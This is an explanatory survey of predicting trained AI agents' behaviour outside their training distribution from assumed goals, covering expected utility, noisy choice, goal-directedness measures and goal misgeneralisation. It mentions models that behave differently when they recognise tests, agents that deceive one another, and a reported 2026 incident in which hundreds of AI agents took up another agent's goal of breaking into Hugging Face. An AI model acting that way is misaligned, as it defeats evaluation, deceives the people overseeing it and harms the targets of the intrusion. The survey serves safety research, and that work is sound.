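# Predicting how trained agents behave outside their training distribution from assumed goals

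## What goes into a prediction from goals?

Predicting an agent from its goals means working out what it will do from assumptions about what it wants, what it believes about its surroundings, and how it chooses actions based on the two. People often predict one another this way. Computer scientists have expressed the method mathematically and now apply it to trained AI systems, such as robot controllers and language-model assistants, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Prediction is harder, and matters most for safety, when a system faces a situation that its training never contained.

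Developers have less need of a theory where they can test such a situation directly, but there are too many situations to test them all. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the relevant ones are all those in which someone might realistically deploy a language-model agent and it could do harm, and neither condition rules out many. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which OECD.AI summarises in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, found that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

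*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the usual pre-release tests fail to predict behaviour in deployment. They cover too few uses and rely on prompts chosen for their difficulty, and models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. The team, at OpenAI, instead took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real-world rate then changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts on the categories where both methods apply. The method forecasts well without assuming anything about goals, but it needs a record of similar use, which a first deployment of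 a new kind lacks. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, want predictions from goals and beliefs for situations where full safety testing is not feasible.

### Agents, training and environments

Training produces a *policy*, a rule, possibly random, for choosing what the agent does next based on what it has observed. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent met during training and how often it met each one. If a warehouse robot drove over ten thousand dry floors and three wet ones in training, wet floors are a tiny part of its training distribution. A *distribution shift* is a change in the environment that puts the agent in situations that were rare or absent in training, such as moving the robot to a building with a leaking roof.

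An agent's training reward is easy to confuse with its utility function. In reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, the *training reward* is the score developers give the agent's behaviour, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's policy to increase it. A *utility function* is a score over outcomes that an observer ascribes to the agent to represent its own goal; nobody writes it into the agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, warns that the utility function is often not simply a copy of the training reward, especially when the agent's new environment differs from the training environment.

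The agent's *world model* is its internal account of how the environment responds to actions. This account may be explicit or only implied by the agent's behaviour, and it can be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone has the right goal, but its map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

Much of the theory about unfamiliar environments represents the world model as a *causal model*, which is a set of variables together with the mechanisms that determine each from the others. A causal model can predict the effect of an *intervention*, written do(z), which sets a variable to some value z from outside and replaces whatever normally determines it. Levine uses smoke to explain how intervening differs from observing. Seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not. A record of how often smoke and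 fire occur together is not enough to predict the smoke machine's effect without a causal model.

The theory uses interventions in two ways. First, acting is an intervention, since an agent choosing an action needs to know what would happen if it took that action, which can differ from what usually accompanies the action. Second, a new environment can often be described as the old one plus an intervention. For example, Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI system that learned to choose treatments for ordinary patients and then meets patients on a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value.

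### The rule for choosing

Let U(o) be the utility of an outcome o, and let P̂(o | do(a)) be the probability that the agent's world model gives to that outcome if the agent takes action a. The expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ P̂(o | do(a)) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and the predicted action is the one for which EU(a) is highest. When an action has long consequences, o stands for a whole course of events, including the agent's own later choices.

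The hat on the P marks the agent's probabilities, not the true ones. Bellot and colleagues define choice in the same way and add that there is, in principle, no reason to expect the agent's model to match reality. An observer who puts the true probabilities into the formula works out what would be best for the agent to do, not what it will do. The two can differ in unfamiliar situations. After successful training they may agree in familiar ones, because training tends to correct an agent that misjudges the effects of its actions there. An agent whose beliefs about those effects are right in the training environment is called *grounded*.

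The classical reason for modelling an agent as maximising expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine sets out. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, has no cycles in its preferences, does not reverse them abruptly when a probability changes slightly, and keeps its preference between two gambles when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third one. Then it behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Levine also notes that exact maximisation over long courses of events takes more computing power than any real agent has.

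The choice rule is therefore an assumption, just as the goal and the beliefs are. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, argue this for language models playing games in which private gain conflicts with the group's welfare and the environment. A model that cooperates may value the other player's payoff, expect a favour in return, or have misjudged its partner. One that looks selfish may only be planning one move ahead. An observer who assumes that the model maximises perfectly will mistake its errors for preferences. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the goal jointly with several habits of choice, including how steeply the model discounts later consequences, how often it looks only one step ahead and how strongly it favours repeating its last action.

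### A delivery robot

Suppose engineers trained a delivery robot in a building where the parcels were always behind a green door. They then move it to a new building, where the parcel is behind a red door on the far side of a footbridge and the green door leads to an empty room. The robot can sense where the parcel is, but it can't be sure the bridge will hold. Reaching its target is worth 10 to the robot, falling is worth -10, and staying put is worth 0. Any walk also uses a tiny amount of battery, just enough to break ties.

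If the robot wants parcels and gives the bridge a probability p of holding, crossing has an expected utility of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At p = 0.9 that is 8, and the robot crosses. At p = 0.2 it is −6, and the robot stays where it is. If the robot instead wants green doors, it gains nothing by crossing and risks a fall, so it heads for the green door whatever it believes about the bridge.

| Assumed goal | Belief that the bridge holds | Cross the bridge | Go to the green door | Stay | Predicted action |
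|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 0.9 | 8 | about 0 | 0 | Crosses |
| Parcels | 0.2 | −6 | about 0 | 0 | Stays |
| Green doors | 0.9 | −1 | about 10 | 0 | Goes to the green door |
| Green doors | 0.2 | −8 | about 10 | 0 | Goes to the green door |

Whether a parcel-seeking robot walks onto the bridge depends on how strong it believes the bridge is, even if that belief is wrong. The observer needs only a rough estimate of this belief, since every value of p above one half gives the same prediction. The robot's goal is harder to establish. In the old building, a robot that wanted parcels would have behaved the same as one that wanted green doors, so the observer can't tell from the training record which one the engineers built. If the robot wants green doors, its trip to the empty room is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal that agreed with the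 intended one in training.

If the observer predicts a crossing and the robot stays put, the observer was probably wrong about the robot's beliefs. The robot wanted the parcel but distrusted the bridge. If the robot goes to the green door instead, the observer probably assumed the wrong goal. But without the sensors, a robot that wants parcels and still believes they are behind green doors would do the same. Or the robot may have had no stable goal and only been repeating a sequence of turns that used to work. The remedies differ because better information helps a robot with false beliefs but not one that wants green doors. If the robot acts on habit, predicting its behavior from goals is the wrong method.

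### Choice with noise

Few agents pick the best option every time. The standard way to allow for this is *noisy choice*, or Boltzmann choice, on which better options are exponentially more likely but never certain:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)), summed over all available actions b.

The number β measures how reliably the agent follows its own evaluation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the agent chooses completely at random when β is zero, and always takes the option it rates highest as β approaches infinity. For values in between, the agent often picks options it rates slightly below the best, but rarely picks ones it rates much lower.

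If the parcel-seeking robot that trusts the bridge at 0.9 can only cross (expected utility 8) or stay (0), it crosses 98% of the time with β = 0.5 and 69% of the time with β = 0.1. At the lower β, a single refusal is therefore weak evidence against the assumed goal or belief. Doubling every utility has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is careless with strong preferences or careful with mild ones.

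*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from two assumptions. The first is that a better action is always more likely than a worse one. The second is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference d in their values, whatever other actions are available. Call that ratio ψ(d). With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third. Hence ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. Pitis offers the two assumptions as standards for designing agents, so we still need to measure whether a given trained agent meets them.

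The assumption about the menu fails when several options are nearly identical. If the robot with β = 0.1 is also given ten doors to empty rooms, each worth about 0, its predicted chance of crossing drops from 69% to 17%. No sensible observer would expect that drop, since nothing about the parcel or the bridge has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends looking for alternatives and mentions random-utility models, in which the agent adds a random error to each utility and picks the option with the highest total.

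### Where the approach comes from

The modern pairing of beliefs with wants goes back to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he explained an action by a "primary reason", a belief together with a desire. For example, someone flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch will turn it on. Davidson held that such reasons also cause the action. But he resisted the idea that explanations by reasons could be turned into a predictive science, so he would probably have doubted some of the later hopes for predicting behaviour this way.

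Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made prediction the purpose of attributing beliefs and desires to a system. One can predict a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or from what its designer built it to do, as when someone predicts an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it (the design stance). When both are impractical, one can take the *intentional stance*. This means treating the system as a rational agent, working out which beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and which desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, one might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook.

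By default, Dennett assumes that a system believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available, and that it has the desires it ought to have. He also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards where necessary. The defaults for beliefs and desires are shaky for a trained agent in a new environment. The agent has experience only of the training distribution, and the desires it "ought" to have are the ones its developers intended, which it may not have.

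Computer scientists then turned the recipe into calculation. Milch and Koller, in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2000), represented an agent's situation as an influence diagram, a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, and solved for the best decisions by working backwards from the last one. An observer can use the same method to infer facts from actions. In their invented example, it would be irrational for Iraq to buy anthrax if the American vaccine worked, so learning that Iraq has bought it makes it less likely that the vaccine works. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the task of inferring goals from behaviour as recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, and notes that many reward functions usually fit. Cognitive scientists use related models of how people ordinarily infer what others think and want. *Language-Informed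 Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), for instance, assumes that observers expect others to hold beliefs consistent with what they see and to pursue their goals efficiently.

### "As if"

These predictions don't require a robot to want parcels the way a person wants things. Bellot and colleagues compare such descriptions to saying that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, which is useful because it suggests what bears might do as the climate changes. They use causal models to represent whatever process produces the decisions, and make no claim about the system's actual cognitive architecture. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that sometimes deceive one another, similarly defends its vocabulary by arguing that ascribing a goal based on the first half of a run makes the second half much easier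 to predict, without implying human-like mental states.

Philosophers disagree about whether the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is evidence that it really is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that requires no assumptions about the system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, perhaps even indispensable, this is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Dennett's position in 1981 was closer to the second view. He held that a system the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The robot's expected utilities are the same on either view, and they do not depend on whether it is conscious.

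A blunter objection is that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents. He cites the July 2026 hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of breaking into the site after another AI agent, rather than a human, gave it to them.

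## When does describing a system by its goals help to predict it?

Assuming that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour until the observer specifies a utility function. Any policy, however senseless, maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every course of events in which the system follows that policy and 0 to all others. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature that only twitches, with a utility function that returns 1 for whatever it does.

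A utility function can also fit behaviour that looks plainly irrational. Suppose someone pays a penny at one o'clock to swap an apple for a banana, another at two to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third at three to get the apple back. They have spent three pennies to end up with the apple they started with. But every trade is a good one under a utility function that ranks bananas highest at one, carrots at two and apples at three.

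A utility function is useless for prediction if the observer has to know what the system will do before writing the function down. A delivery robot that seeks parcels, one that seeks green doors and one that repeats the turns it made before all maximise some utility function, so knowing that a robot maximises utility doesn't tell us which way it will go in a new building.

### What gives a goal content

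A goal helps predict an agent's behavior when its utility function is simple, is defined over outcomes rather than the agent's own actions, and stays the same across environments. If the robot's old building has 100 junctions, a list of its turns there has 100 entries and doesn't help predict its turns in the new building. The description "it wants parcels", together with a map, predicts the turns in both. If the observer may choose a new utility function for each building, the description again rules out no behavior.

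According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, describing a system by its goal is worthwhile when it yields a shorter program for predicting the system. For a twitching robot, the program that mentions a goal is longer and predicts no better.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a similar comparison between a falling stone and the Go program AlphaGo. Newton's laws predict the stone's parabolic path more easily than a goal of reaching the ground, which doesn't explain the path's shape. AlphaGo is simpler to describe by its goal of winning at Go than by its policy network, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

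### Probable and predictive

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed in 2023 that arguments about an AI system's "objective" need a definition of the word that is both probable and predictive. A definition is *probable* if we can confidently expect future systems to have an objective in that sense, and *predictive* if we could use the objective to predict what the system does in novel situations. Shah found that none of the usual definitions met both conditions.

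| What "the objective" refers to | Probable? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward | Yes | No |
| A metric inside the network that it uses to evaluate outcomes and choose actions | No | Yes |
| Whatever the network loosely optimises for | Yes | No |
| Any utility function that fits behaviour in all situations, however contrived | Yes | No |
| A simple utility function that fits behaviour in all situations | No | Yes |
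| A utility function that fits behaviour in training | Yes | No |

The training reward is not predictive because systems in unfamiliar situations typically break, and sometimes competently pursue something else. A utility function fitted to training behaviour is not predictive either, because many others fit equally well but imply different behaviour in new situations. A "no" under "probable" means only that Shah saw no strong argument that deep learning produces such objectives. It may still often produce them.

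Shah would rather drop the word "goal" and state the inference directly: in training the system tended to do X, so in situation Y it will probably do Z, for reason R. One objection is that people predict each other well by talking about goals, and human brains are also large learned networks. Shah replied that we have long experience of other people and can consult our own minds, but have neither advantage with AI. Observers can partly make up for the lack of experience by watching a particular agent in more and more settings. They can then check whether a simple goal predicts that agent's behavior, whatever is true of AI systems in general.

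### Does competition force AI systems to have predictable goals?

A general argument that capable systems must maximise expected utility might justify more confidence in predicting them from their goals. The best-known attempt at such an argument starts from exploitation. An agent is exploitable here if someone can offer it a series of choices that leaves it with a guaranteed loss, as with the three pennies. Harris's *Summary* of the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* lists three claims that would together make AI behaviour predictable, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict agents that maximise expected utility.

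Bales uses company boards to argue against the claim that AI will avoid being exploited. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, yet boards that decide by majority vote survive fierce competition. Removing every such cycle takes computation that a system could use for something more useful, and has no benefit where nobody can exploit the cycle. It also doesn't protect the system against a trader who knows more about the stock market.

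The best reply claims a tendency rather than a universal rule. A training process that scores results will tend to penalise an agent that repeatedly undoes its own progress, at least in the situations it meets in training. Grace argues that the risk of exploitation creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, judges that systems will probably become more goal-directed as their preferences become more coherent. Bales accepts a version of this argument, in which such pressures push AI towards approximate maximisation, especially where exploitation is a real risk. But this pressure is strongest in situations like those in training, so it gives the least support to predictions about behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

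Avoiding exploitation doesn't imply maximising expected utility, because an agent can avoid exploitation while violating continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Continuity forbids abrupt reversals of preference when a probability changes slightly. An agent violates it if it will pay a penny to remove any chance of some disaster, however small. This behaviour is odd, but it doesn't make the agent exploitable, because the payments don't guarantee it a loss. A defender of the argument can assume continuity as a simplification or use an existing mathematical model that does without it. The gap matters little for practical prediction.

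The last claim, that we can predict maximisers, runs into the triviality problem. Defenders reply that nobody expects an AI system to value walking in circles for its own sake. They add the premise that the agent cares about outcomes. Training that scores an agent on the result of a long task gives some reason to believe this premise. Bales agrees that the claim would be informative if we could restrict the possible utility functions, for example by studying how current training methods shape goals or by arguing that simple goals are more likely. He then asks whether the predictions would come mostly from the knowledge used to make that restriction. They largely would, because an observer who knows only that an agent maximises utility still has to find out that it wants parcels.

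### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a measure of how much a given goal helps to predict a given system's decisions. They model an agent that pursues the goal with some degree of reliability, and measure how much better this model predicts the system's actual decisions than random guessing does.

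To build the model agents, they take every level of expected utility that is attainable and find the most random policy that reaches it. A more orderly policy would build in assumptions about the system beyond how well it does at the goal. In a standard sequential decision problem, where the agent sees the current state, these most-random policies turn out to be noisy choice with different values of the reliability β. The measure is then

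MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P_β(d) − log(1/n) ) ], summed over all decisions,

where d is the action the system takes, P_β(d) is the probability that the model agent gives to it, n is the number of available actions, and E averages over the system's own behaviour.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The model agent predicts the mouse best when it also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which happens at β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

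The score can be read as a measure of evidence. Twenty independent trials with the 80% mouse will typically multiply the odds of "it wants cheese" over "it moves at random" by about 47. For the perfect mouse, the factor is 2 to the power of 20, about a million. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. MacDermott and colleagues also let β be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, as its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

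When the observer does not know the goal, the measure is the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. For the mouse, there are only three: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it together with β to improve the predictions. The search can stop at a utility function that is not the best, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest MEG.

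They tested both versions in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured agents that behaved optimally. The score for the true reward fell, since doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those. The best-scoring goal can therefore give wrong predictions. If the nearest squares were blocked, an agent that wanted any goal square would go to another, but an observer who assumed the narrower goal would not expect this.

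MEG becomes trivial again if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. They avoid the problem by defining utility over other variables, such as the agent's location. A more important weakness for new environments is that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations tested, where a goal may predict well just because it correlates with the true one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that keep predicting well when the environment changes, but they leave testing this to future work.

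### Agent or device?

A simple mechanical rule can also predict behaviour better than random guessing, so Orseau and colleagues compare a goal-seeking description with a mechanical one. They observe a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the mechanical description, the triangle is a "device" whose next move depends on what is directly in front of it and on its last move. The goal-seeking description treats it as an "agent" that aims to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a step on a shortest path to it.

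Each description is a mixture of many hypotheses. The device mixture covers all rules of its kind, with varying amounts of randomness, and the agent mixture covers the four goals, with varying rates of error. Each mixture gives some probability to the moves that the triangle actually made. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / ( P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device) ).

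This comparison automatically penalizes complicated explanations, because a mixture over a vast number of possible rules can give each rule only a little probability, while a mixture over four goals can give each goal a quarter. The table lists the negative logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the moves, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The difference between two mixtures' numbers determines the odds between them.

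| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for device |

A system can be inefficient and still be best described by its goal, as the slow route to the balloon shows. The balloon was hard to reach, and no simple reaction to walls would have led there. In the random case, the odds favour the device description, but both descriptions predict badly, so an observer needs to check how well each one predicts as well as the odds between them.

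In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it, and went to a different one. Describing the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this path worse than describing it as a device (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals occasionally, its score improved to 30.3. So an observer who assumes a single permanent goal can mistake an agent that changes goals for a device that merely reacts.

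These results depend on the choice of candidate goals, which is why Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective. They knew that the four balloons were the possible goals, and a triangle seeking an unlisted corner of the grid might have looked like a device. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures the fit between a system and the observer's chosen model. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese gets the same score as one that doesn't care about it.

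These objections are less serious for predicting a system's behavior than for deciding what it "really" wants. If nothing the mouse does can affect the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese predicts nothing, so a score of zero is appropriate. The different versions of wanting cheese matter only where they lead to different actions, which may happen in a new environment. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about multiple agents is harder to dismiss. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching many agents interact in realistic simulations instead, though they accept that goal measures can be useful in suitable settings.

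### Predicting plans that fail

Many mistakes come from planning too little, but models of noisy choice treat them as slips in picking an action. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it runs out of a randomly drawn search budget. The search favours states that seem close to the goal, with some randomness. The agent then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

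In one puzzle, an agent in a maze tries to reach a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, but it needed to collect two other keys first, so it gets permanently stuck. A perfect planner would never make this mistake, but a planner that searches only a few steps ahead would, because opening the door brings it closer to the gem and its search stops before it finds the problem.

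The same model can be run forwards to predict failures. Suppose the delivery robot needs a keycard from the basement to reach a parcel behind a locked door. If it plans only a few moves ahead, it will probably go to the door and get stuck there. An observer who assumed perfect planning would predict a trip to the basement and, on seeing the robot wait at the door, might wrongly conclude that its goal was to be there.

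Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their planning model mainly by using it to infer goals from behaviour. Eight people watched ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which goal the agent was pursuing. The model's inferences correlated with their judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-choice model. Much of the difference came from backtracking, which the noisy-choice model treats as a fairly likely random reversal and the planning model treats as a sign of a new plan. The planning model also inferred the goals of human players. Three quarters of the way through a run, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building puzzle with five.

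The test on human players involved only five people, and the observer had a short list of possible goals to choose from. The method also depends on a roughly correct guess about how the agent searches. In the word-building puzzle, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agent used a much cruder estimate of its distance from the goal than the model assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of such drops to the agents behaving almost randomly, which makes their goals hard for any observer to infer.

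### Loss of skill or a different goal?

When a trained agent fails in a new environment, it may have lost the skill to reach its goal, or it may be skilfully pursuing a goal that the observer did not assume. In the second case, the goal may not have changed. For example, a robot assumed to seek parcels may have been seeking green doors all along. The distinction matters because practice on wet floors would help a robot that seeks parcels but skids, whereas it would make a robot that seeks green doors faster without correcting which door it goes to.

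*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. It addresses this by testing capabilities first, then making controlled changes to the environment to see whether the agent still pursues the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues in which the tester estimates the agent's capabilities separately, calculates the best behaviour those capabilities allow, and compares the agent's actual behaviour with it.

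Suppose separate tests show that the delivery robot crosses wet floors 90% of the time and opens red doors 95% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a robot that wants the parcel behind a wet floor and a red door should reach it about 86% of the time. A success rate of 84% would fit the assumption that the robot wants the parcel. A rate of 10%, with most runs ending at the green door, would not fit it, and lack of skill would be a poor explanation for the failures.

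In a skill test, the tester can mistake a lack of motive for a lack of skill. For example, a robot whose goal is to reach green doors may ignore a parcel placed across a wet floor even if it can cross. A safer test puts the parcel behind a green door on the far side, so that the robot has to cross the floor whether its goal is the parcel or the door. If the robot gets there, the tester can move the parcel behind a red door, leave the green door in place, and see which door the robot chooses.

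The measures of goal-directedness help to distinguish a robot that has lost its skill from one that is competently pursuing another goal. In the new building, the score for the parcel goal drops in both cases, but the best score over all candidate goals should drop only in the first. A damaged robot that can only turn right might still move in a regular pattern, but the comparison with devices would detect this.

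Limited planning or a false belief can look like a different goal. If the robot goes to the locked door because it plans too few moves ahead, placing the keycard next to the door should fix the problem. If it goes to the green door because it falsely believes the parcel is there, showing it the parcel's real location should change its route. A robot that sees the parcel, has a clear path to it and still heads for the green door probably wants the door or is repeating a habit. Moving the green door somewhere the robot's old sequence of turns would not reach can distinguish the two.

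## How much does behaviour in training reveal about the goal?

An agent's *training-compatible goals* are all the utility functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. An observer who has watched the agent in training can rule out every other goal. The definition takes the agent's beliefs as given, but if the agent is grounded, the observer can instead use the real effects of its actions in training. There is always more than one such utility function, and they can differ in which behaviour is optimal outside training.

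The table lists four goals that fit the delivery robot's record in the old building, where every parcel was behind a green door. In the new building, the parcel is behind the red door across the footbridge.

| Goal | Best action in the old building | Best action in the new building |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels | Go to the green door | Cross the bridge, if it seems safe |
| Green doors | Go to the green door | Go to the green door |
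| Only parcels from behind green doors | Go to the green door | Stay |
| Nothing, since all outcomes are worth the same | Any, including going to the green door | Any |

A million more deliveries in the old building would not rule out any of the four goals. To rule any out, the observer needs to see the agent in a different kind of situation, such as one with a parcel behind a red door.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small numerical example. An assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It scores each flight by adding up weights for each unit of cost, each stop and flying at night. Alice once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over one-stop flights costing 4 (night) and 8 (day). Another time she chose a non-stop night flight costing 8 over one-stop flights costing 5 (night) and 7 (day). Her true weights are −1 for cost,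 −5 for stops and −3 for night, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 also fit both choices, because only one flight was non-stop each time. If she then has to choose between non-stop flights costing 5 (day) and 8 (night), they score −5 and −11 under her true weights but 5 and 10 under the other weights, so an assistant using the other weights would book the expensive night flight.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

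Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering an agent's reward function from its behaviour. "Reward" here means the agent's own utility function rather than the training reward.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem of Ng and Russell that describes the compatible rewards exactly. Suppose that being in state s earns R(s), and that the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows its observed policy. The policy is optimal for R if and only if, in every state and for every alternative action a,

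expected V of the next state under the chosen action ≥ expected V of the next state under a.

V depends linearly on R, so each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, just as each of Alice's choices gives a linear inequality in her weights. The compatible rewards are those that satisfy every inequality. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because it makes every action equally good.

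Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. Amin and Singh therefore treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states as the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Moving the zero point adds the same bonus to every state, which is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long a run lasts. Otherwise the agent might prolong the run to collect the bonus more times.

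*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change that also leaves the best behaviour the same. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the lobby has a potential of 5, while everywhere else has 0. The robot then gets a bonus of 4.5 for entering the lobby and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, the penalty is worth 4.5 after discounting, so the visit has no net effect. Over a whole run, the extra terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the robot can't change. An observer who assumed that the robot's goal included this bonus and penalty would therefore still predict its behaviour correctly, even in a building with a different layout.

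*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from different kinds of data, even with unlimited data. An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much, so many reward functions fit its behaviour. An agent that chooses noisily reveals more to an observer who knows the noise parameter β, because how often it makes a given mistake shows how much worse that action is than the best one.

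The observer can predict the agent's action in a new situation without identifying a single reward, provided that every reward compatible with the data recommends the same action there. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare how much ambiguity about the reward the data leave with how much the intended use allows.

### Rewards that fit one environment and fail in another

Even perfect knowledge of an agent's noisy choices leaves its reward ambiguous in a way that matters in new environments. When an action can lead to several places, behaviour depends only on the average reward over those places. Suppose the lift in the old building stops on floor 2 half the time and on floor 3 the other half, and the reward for a ride depends on where it ends. Taking the stairs gives a reward of 3. In the new building, the lift always stops on floor 2.

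| Reward if the ride ends on floor 2 | Reward if it ends on floor 3 | Average in the old building | Value in the new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | −2 | 4 | 10 |

In the old building, all three rewards make the lift better than the stairs by the same amount. In the new building, the second reward makes the stairs better. An observer who assumed the wrong reward would predict every choice correctly until the agent moved to the new building.

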